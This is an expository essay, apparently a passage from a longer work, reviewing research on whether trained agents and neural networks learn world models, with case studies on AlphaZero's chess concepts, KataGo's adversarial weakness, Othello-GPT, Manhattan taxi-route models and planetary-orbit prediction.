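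The set of goals is small only compared with all possible goals. The experimental environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, and with fifty attempts at each, the examiner needs about 100,000 goals. The goals are also more complex than they sound, since "exactly 25 openings in 50 pushes" joins more than 100 trillion possible orderings with "or". *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) avoids this complexity by using goals with only two alternatives each, such as five openings in a row or eight failures in a row. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in Theorem 1's general bound.

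Such a set is narrow in form, since every task is a choice between two counts, but together the tasks cover every transition in the environment. If no task involves the door, the proof doesn't show that the agent must know how often it opens. The result therefore supports the idea that uniform training with wide coverage produces broad understanding, but not the idea that mastering one part of the environment brings knowledge of the rest.

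An agent may also have this information without being able to use it. It could memorise the correct first action for each of the 100,000 goals, along with a rule for returning to each state. Its policy would then determine the transition probabilities as accurately as a planner's, but the agent might still fail when given a new kind of goal. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Training on a large world seems unlikely to produce a memorised table, because general rules take up less room, but the theorem doesn't address how networks learn.

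The theorem refutes only part of Brooks's argument. His approach was attractive because it promised to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, but agents with many distant goals can't avoid it. If nobody can learn the dynamics of an environment, nobody can train an agent with a guaranteed low failure rate on long tasks there. Brooks may still be right that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit internal representations, because the theorem doesn't specify how the agent stores the information.

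### One goal in many environments

Theorem 1 does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, which always has the same goal and can't answer an examiner's questions about bells and lights. An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), comes closer because it keeps a single objective fixed and varies the environment.

Their environment is a network of variables, each of which depends on its direct causes. A change sets a variable to a fixed value, or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables. The examiner can also pick at random among several changes, in chosen proportions. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments, if the agent makes the best decision under every such change, its decisions are enough to work out which variables cause which others, and with what probabilities,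 among those that influence its objective. The proof again uses the point at which a decision switches, this time as the proportions vary. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in the recovered model grows linearly with the shortfall.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't prescribe at random there to find out what works. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms she sees.

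If the dog in the factory yard chews cables, it affects paperclip output, so a system that forecasts output well under every change to the yard must have learned how the dog, the cable and the output are connected. If the dog is harmless, the theorem doesn't imply that the system has learned anything about it. One goal can therefore force a system to learn a detailed model of everything that affects that goal, provided circumstances vary enough. The proof assumes that the agent's decisions don't alter the environment, so it covers the forecaster but not a controller that shuts the door. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The proof also requires the agent to handle changes to every variable. That requirement is harder to relax, and they expect an agent that handles changes to fewer variables to yield a less complete model.

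An agent could also use a causal model to pursue any other objective in the same environment, without new data. Richens and Everitt suggest that this is how training on a narrow objective could produce general competence. They add that an agent with an incentive to learn such a model may still fail, because the training data may not contain enough information. For example, if a disease and a symptom always appear together in the records, the agent usually can't learn from them which causes the other, however strongly it is rewarded for accurate forecasts.

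Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose each state records the weather and a barometer reading. The transition probabilities give the chance that each combination follows each action, but they don't determine whether the weather moves the needle or the reverse. An agent doesn't need to know this to pursue new goals in an unchanged world, but it does need to know it to cope after someone jams the needle.

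Both theorems improve on the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as the controller's model, and people often cite their theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. But a deterministic policy may prescribe the same action in every state, so a heater that is permanently on could count as having a model. By contrast, an agent that always rang the bell would soon fail the examiner's goals about the door.

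### Random choices, hidden states and models in pieces

Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic agent that sees everything. Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the bell and the light would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would carry no information about the door. Below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier option whenever the difference is large. The extended guarantee is looser, with a limit of about 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for Theorem 1.

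He also proved that the result holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if all states look alike to it. He calls this counterintuitive, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states. With no deadline, an agent can satisfy them as well as possible by moving at random after its first action. It needs to know the relevant probability only to choose that first action, and it may reach a goal without any sign of having reached it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

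In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise that an agent could meet the same standard at every goal depth. They proved that if a deterministic agent chooses using only the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given level below 1 at some depth. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on one step does only about 37 per cent as well on a goal that repeats the step independently a hundred times. Ever deeper goals therefore don't guarantee an ever more accurate model for such agents, although the theorem still holds at any depth where the agent meets the standard.

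They propose examining transitions one at a time. An agent that does well on the goals for one transition must have an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if it does badly on other goals. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, their limit on the error is about 0.04, roughly half of Theorem 1's, though most of that limit comes from a term that doesn't shrink with depth. Their procedure has to start from the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a transition the examiner already understands, but can't discover how an unfamiliar environment works. Where the agent performs badly, its behaviour fits more than one model, and an observer can't tell whether the agent misunderstands the world or plans poorly.

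In a maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when sent to write on the paper it often went in circles. The experiment's design partly produced this contrast, since the agent planned with an explicit model and the experimenters put the pen and paper where they had failed to verify that model. The result still illustrates how an agent can seem to understand its whole world as long as its goals involve only the parts it has learned.

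## Chess concepts that AlphaZero learned from wins and losses

The theorems about world models assume an agent that already performs well and don't explain how training could produce one. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, shows what gradient descent can find when the only goal is to win. It was given the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself, without human games to learn from or any advice about strategy.

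### Two predictions and a search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and computes a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually arrives at better move probabilities, π, than the network's own. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's probabilities and the final result. For the moves, the loss is

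−Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the possible moves a

and further terms penalise errors in the predicted result and large parameter values.

Suppose the search gives two reasonable moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A network that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has a loss of about 1.64. If it matches the search exactly, the loss falls to 0.61, the lowest possible value. A better network also makes the search better, so the targets improve as training continues.

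The loss has no term for piece value, king safety or resemblance to human play. The network's input contains the current board position, the seven before it and details that the rules require, such as whether a player may still castle. If the network treats a queen as worth more than a pawn, it must have learned this from the games.

### What, when and where

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network for a million steps and probed it for human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They defined each concept as a quantity that a computer can calculate from a position. The study's 2021 preprint lists 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation. These include material (the total worth of the pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack) and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves,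 such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, it trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many points during training. It plotted the probes' scores to show which concepts the network had learned, when it had learned them, and in which blocks the information was present. Because the positions stayed the same, any change in a score had to come from a change in the network. Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network served as baselines.

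For numerical concepts, the score was r², the share of the variation between positions that the probe accounts for. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8.

Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. From 64,000 steps onwards, their r² exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks. Many other concepts were also hard to predict until about 32,000 steps, when the probes' scores began to rise quickly. Most of the rise was in the first half of the network. A second training run produced similar plots.

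The probes did not find every concept. They did poorly throughout on the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their bishop, and they scored close to zero everywhere on a few concepts. They did worst on pawn concepts as a group, but this may reflect how the probes were built. The researchers limited each probe to a small share of the 16,384 activations in a block, and a concept that depends on many pawns may be spread over more of them.

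Other concepts were readable in the trained network's early blocks and then faded, so a researcher who examined only the final block would have missed them. This happened to threats and to imbalance, which compares the combinations of pieces that the two sides have. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for intermediate calculations and then drops it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

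In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because separate code extends its search to the end of the exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the rest of the exchange. If this explanation is right, what a network learns from an objective depends partly on what the rest of the system already does.

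### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position, v, from a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts, and tracked the weights through training. At the start, none of the weights differed reliably from zero. By 2,000 steps, the weights for material and space, which measures a player's safe squares in the centre, were reliably different from zero. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but became large only from about 32,000. The weight for imbalance stayed small throughout. The preprint had described space as a late and weak influence, so its place in this order is less certain than that of material.

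In a separate test, the researchers used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps on game results alone, the weights were close to the values beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

The order makes sense given that AlphaZero always played against a recent version of itself. An extra queen helps even a player who moves almost at random, but an exposed king does little harm until the opponent knows how to attack it. King safety could therefore begin to affect results only after AlphaZero had become better at attacking.

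Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions from the games before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps beat the version from 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to the older version's crude grasp of material. The version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. He thought the newer version was mainly better at judging king safety, though it seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

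AlphaZero's opening play changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Over the next 30,000 or so, it adopted the standard advances of the king's pawn and the queen's pawn.

Repeated training runs did not always produce the same preferences, however. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent, while the other two gave the alternative 89 and 86 per cent. But the piece values were similar across runs. Training on wins and losses seems to have required the network to learn what a rook is worth, while its preference between the two replies depended on chance.

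### Does the network use these concepts?

McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The network may represent something that merely accompanies a concept in the test positions, and there is no score above which a concept is definitely present. Chess concepts are also hard to manipulate separately. Suppose Black's queen stands between Black's king and a white rook. An experimenter who moves the queen out of the rook's path removes the threat to the queen but puts the king in check.

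Altering the activations avoids this difficulty. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found a direction in AlphaZero's activations for each theme in a standard collection of strategic chess puzzles. When they pushed the activations slightly in that direction while the network chose a move, it solved more of the puzzles on that theme. Directions that identified the theme more reliably in new positions helped more, which suggests that the improvement depended on what the direction represented.

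Researchers also disagree about whether the network looks ahead by itself, without the search. McGrath and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Their probes could detect whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were the opponent's turn, and their accuracy kept rising through the whole network.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found causal evidence in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied its network with the search turned off. On selected puzzles, they replaced the activations for single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. The network's choice of move worsened unusually sharply when they did this to the square that one of its pieces would move to on its next turn in the best line of play. A simple probe could also predict that later move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line. The network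 evidently used information about a future move to choose the present one, at least in sharp tactical positions, but the results do not show that it runs a general search internally.

### Concepts that human games lack

Probing for listed concepts can't reveal anything that people haven't already thought of. The journal version of the Schut study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes a search for concepts without human labels. From any position, AlphaZero's search finds a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a vector v, involving as few activations as possible, that satisfies

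v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step they compared. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. The vector thus picks out something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

This method produces many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. To check whether a candidate could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than one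 in fifty of the original candidates.

Here, a "new" concept is one that fits AlphaZero's play better than the sampled human play in the reconstruction test. Some grandmaster may still have used it, because the test compares only samples of games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of the surviving concepts combine known ideas in unfamiliar ways.

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero preferred to move the bishop further up the board first, where Black would be tempted to chase it away with a pawn, and then bring it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

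Kramnik and three other leading grandmasters, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, took part in a test of whether people could learn such concepts. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred play in the same puzzles, and finally attempted unseen puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

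All four players' scores rose: from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the results for the 13 concepts (eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles) imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is still more than twice that. The lack of a comparison group that studied unrelated positions is a more serious problem. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is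 less likely for grandmasters, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. But the scoring may also have missed some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

### Marks of the objective

Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero and people play differently partly because they have different objectives. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its moves are suited to an opponent who knows as much as it does. A person in a drawn position may choose a slightly worse move that makes the game more confusing, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. A person who is ahead will often simplify the position to finish quickly and save energy. AlphaZero's training loss has no penalty for long games, and AlphaZero sometimes chose a slow strategic win where the grandmasters preferred a faster route. Schut and colleagues also mention that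 AlphaZero can calculate far more than a person can.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had shown a similar effect. When it was ahead, it sometimes played moves that looked slack because they gave away points for no visible reason. The player with more points wins in Go, and AlphaGo's objective counted a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. If one move gives a 95% chance of winning, probably by 20 points, and another gives a 97% chance, probably by half a point, a program that maximises its chance of winning will choose the second.

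A more serious gap is in positions that rarely come up in self-play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a program they had trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained largely by AlphaZero's method. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to recognise the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Human experts could use the same trick without a computer's help.

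This weakness has been hard to fix. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

A program with a fully correct concept of when stones are safe would not make this mistake. KataGo must have learned a concept that matches the correct one in nearly all the positions that strong players reach, but fails in positions they seldom reach. This differs from goal misgeneralisation because KataGo's goal was presumably still to win, and the fault was in its concept of safety.

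### Why winning was enough

AlphaZero shows that a single narrow goal can lead to a rich set of concepts. This is compatible with the claim that a paperclip maximiser would never learn about dogs, because the post that made the claim exempted Go, and the exemption fits chess too. Moving one pawn by one square often changes the best move and the likely result, so a strong player can safely ignore few differences between positions. In terms of state abstraction, the objective allows a learner to merge very few positions.

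AlphaZero also gets plenty of feedback. A million training steps with 4,096 positions each amount to about 4 billion samples, though many positions appear more than once. Each sample includes the result of the game, which is a weak signal because one blunder can lose a game after forty good moves. It also includes the search's probabilities for all the legal moves, which contain much more information. Predicting these probabilities helps in the same way as the auxiliary task in the paperclip factory, except that it concerns winning directly. And because AlphaZero's opponent improves at the same rate as AlphaZero, the games keep exposing new weaknesses, at least those that its own style of play can reveal.

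Learning these concepts did not turn them into drives. A program with a drive to collect material would keep its queen even when giving it up would win the game. AlphaZero gives material heavy weight when it evaluates a position, but it plans queen sacrifices when they lead to an advantage. The search might be overriding a drive for material in the network, so the sacrifices are evidence about the whole program, not the network alone. On this evidence, material is an instrumental concept for AlphaZero, much as money is for someone who spends it freely on things they want more.

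The concepts also applied only to chess. The chess network's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that describe pieces and a few rules, and its output is a list of chess moves and an estimate of the result, so it cannot receive a question about anything else. Its chess knowledge did not carry over to Go either, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Understanding king safety might help with defending a castle, but only a person could make that connection. The only learners known to have picked up AlphaZero's unusual concepts from its examples are earlier versions of AlphaZero and, perhaps, four grandmasters, and they too applied them only to chess.

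## Predicting Othello moves, taxi routes and planetary orbits

AlphaZero's input included the position on the board. A network that predicts sequences often has much less information, perhaps only a list of moves, turns or coordinates, without the board, the streets or the forces that produced them. To predict well, it might have to reconstruct what is missing, or correlations between the items in the list might be enough. Researchers have tested this on small networks and artificial data, where they know exactly what produced the sequences.

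### Othello-GPT's hidden board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the discs' colours requires following all the captures.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid or that the game has two players. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

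In random games, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves. With ten legal moves, the average loss is about 2.30. If the network gives one of them a probability of only 0.001, the average rises to 2.67. Mistakes about the discs' colours lead to errors like this one, so they raise the loss even though the loss formula has no term for the board.

On new games, the network trained on random games made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. The network trained on championship games made illegal predictions about 5 per cent of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without the quarter of all possible games that began with one particular opening move. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent on sequences that were not in its training data.

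They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares using the best layer of the trained network, and about 26 per cent using an untrained one. The untrained network's error rate is roughly what a probe would get by telling occupied squares from empty ones and guessing the colours.

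To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output changed for a single square. They then let the rest of the computation run and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised continuations can't easily explain this, because no training game contains such a board.

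### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had misread the discs' colours at least 20 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a more complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belongs to the player about to move, and that a linear probe can read this easily.

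If we write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 for Black's turn and −1 for White's, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is positive. No weighted sum of the two gives the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe for black and white fails even though the network has the information.

The prediction task probably explains why the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". A legal move always traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so with "mine" and "yours" the network can use the same rule on every turn. With "black" and "white", it would need two versions of the rule.

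The result holds across several architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

The network's method for working out the board is less impressive. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues described its computations as "bags of heuristics". One such rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, while B4 is "yours" and C4 is "mine", then B4 becomes "mine". Many rules like this, each for one part of the board, can get the board right most of the time without any general rule for captures.

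### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed criteria for deciding whether a network has a world model. They split the network's computation into two parts, one from the input x to some internal activations f₁(x), and one from there to the output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g, such as a weighted sum, satisfies

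g(f₁(x)) = φ(w)

where w is the state of the world that produced x, and φ(w) is a simplified description of it, such as the position on a board. In practice, the two sides need only match approximately.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract the description directly from the input, and *emergent* only if none can extract it from the output. It is *causal* if it affects the output in the way its content predicts. It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs. Accurate predictions alone do not meet the criteria, because a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses. The criteria require only a description of the current state, not transition probabilities.

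Othello-GPT meets the criteria when trained on random games. No weighted sum of the moves gives the colours of the discs, different boards can have the same legal moves, and the interventions show that the network's representation of the board affects its predictions. The local rules don't disqualify it, since the criteria don't restrict how a network computes its description. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network may combine a world model with brittle rules, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

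### Legal turns and an impossible map

A network can make excellent predictions without meeting these criteria. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes through Manhattan from records of taxi rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks.

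Almost every turn the models predicted was legal. For new pairs of origin and destination, they produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues proved that a model has recovered the map if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every possible sequence. But a model can predict the next token almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the map. Their example is a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal, because columns rarely fill until near the end.

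A better test covers several moves at once. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when the real ones couldn't account for a route. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

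They then replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns, as if a road were closed. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would include a detour, and a single detour seems to have been enough to make the model fail in most cases. When the chance was 10 per cent, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when the chance was 75 per cent.

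But the impossible map doesn't prove that the random-walk model lacked a correct one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the model's activations, each with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection near the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the correct turn from the new position. Probes could also correctly predict where a turn would lead in 89 per cent of cases at intersections left out of their training.

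On this account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its current position. Its representations of about 4,500 intersections lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens mainly late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation very rare in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The remaining failures suggest this explanation is incomplete.

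The random-walk model therefore meets the 2025 criteria, despite its poor results on the behavioural tests. The shortest-route model does not meet them, at least for most of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in its activations to the same standard. The model did represent the direction of the destination, which is most of the information a taxi needs if it never leaves the best route.

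### Accurate orbits and a missing force

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output forces. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly, because people use theories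 this way.

The predicted forces were inaccurate. To find out what law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. The same program found the correct law when given forces predicted by a comparison system that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

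The comparison may have been somewhat unfair. The sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet is also harder to accelerate, so its mass hardly affects its orbit. Representing the mass would therefore do little to help a network trained only to predict positions, whereas the comparison system was given the mass directly. But this doesn't explain why the distance was missing.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and even after training it represented only roughly which intervals were close together. This made it very hard for the network to work out the gravitational force, which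 depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues then used plain numbers as coordinates, with simplified orbits, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (r² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

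r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which the force determines. The network with 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, since fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. On the training objective itself, then, Kepler's method did better than Newton's.

Neither study establishes a world model by the 2025 criteria. The fine-tuning experiment tested how the network learns a new task and did not look for a representation of force in its activations. Liu and colleagues looked for one but did not intervene on it, so they have no evidence that it affects the network's predictions. The equation above shows that the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. A probe could therefore probably read the components of the force from any network that computes the next position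 from the last two, whether or not the network uses them. The probe for the size of the force is better evidence, because the size is not a weighted sum of these positions.

### Why prediction sometimes needs the hidden state

In all these experiments, the loss scores one token or position at a time, so models benefit first from learning distinctions that affect what comes next. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. The random-walk taxi model also tends to represent intersections similarly if they allow the same turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller version of it learned to distinguish these groups first and individual intersections later. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well improved its representation of the streets. Probes then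 identified where a turn would lead in 95 per cent of cases, up from 82 per cent.

The variety of the data matters at least as much. A taxi that always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so the loss does not depend on what lies off the route. In Othello, the model trained on random games played almost perfectly after the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while the model trained on championship games failed immediately. The varied datasets were also much larger, but size can't be the whole explanation. The second taxi model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the first, all of them close to shortest routes, and it handled detours no better.

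Even with varied data, a network need not learn the true mechanism if a simpler or more robust rule predicts equally well. An ellipse fits every orbit in the simplified data, and training never requires the network to predict how an apple falls. Othello seems to have no such shortcut, since a network that ignores the colours of the discs can't predict which moves are legal. A network has to represent a hidden state when different states soon produce different data, training includes enough of those states, and no other summary predicts as well.

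### Many subjects in one loss

Ordinary text comes closer to meeting these conditions than shortest taxi routes do, because it covers most subjects and describes them in many ways. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that one of its artificial neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing this neuron at different values. They had not trained the network to recognise sentiment, but a reviewer's mood affects which words come next.

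Large language models also need concepts for chemistry, law and family quarrels, since each helps predict some of the text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models, which work only for some inputs, are the most we can hope for in such general systems. They also warn against crediting the network with structure that is already in its data. Simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of the world's geography, so finding such a map in a language model doesn't prove that the model learned it.

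If training on many tasks narrows the choice of useful concepts, networks trained differently might still learn similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models should converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more general. The reasoning resembles Grimm and colleagues' result on value equivalence.

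Their evidence comes from networks trained on either pictures or text. For each image in a collection from Wikipedia, they found the other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same with the captions in a language model and measured how often the two lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists tended to overlap with those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly to one another.

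The 2026 evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs of inputs to measure how much similarity appears by chance. Some measures gave higher chance scores to wider networks, and searching for the best match between any two layers favoured deeper networks. After they corrected for both effects, agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, but most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for searching over layers could have removed the overall convergence, so they consider it an open question whether overall structure converges.

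*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a measure of overall structure where 1 is a perfect match, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864. Similarity between language models can therefore come from their shared architecture, without any learning. Shared architecture is a less convincing explanation for the agreement between vision and language models, which process different inputs. Something in the images and captions must account for that match, though it could just as well be how people describe pictures as what the pictures show.

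### What the prediction objective leaves behind

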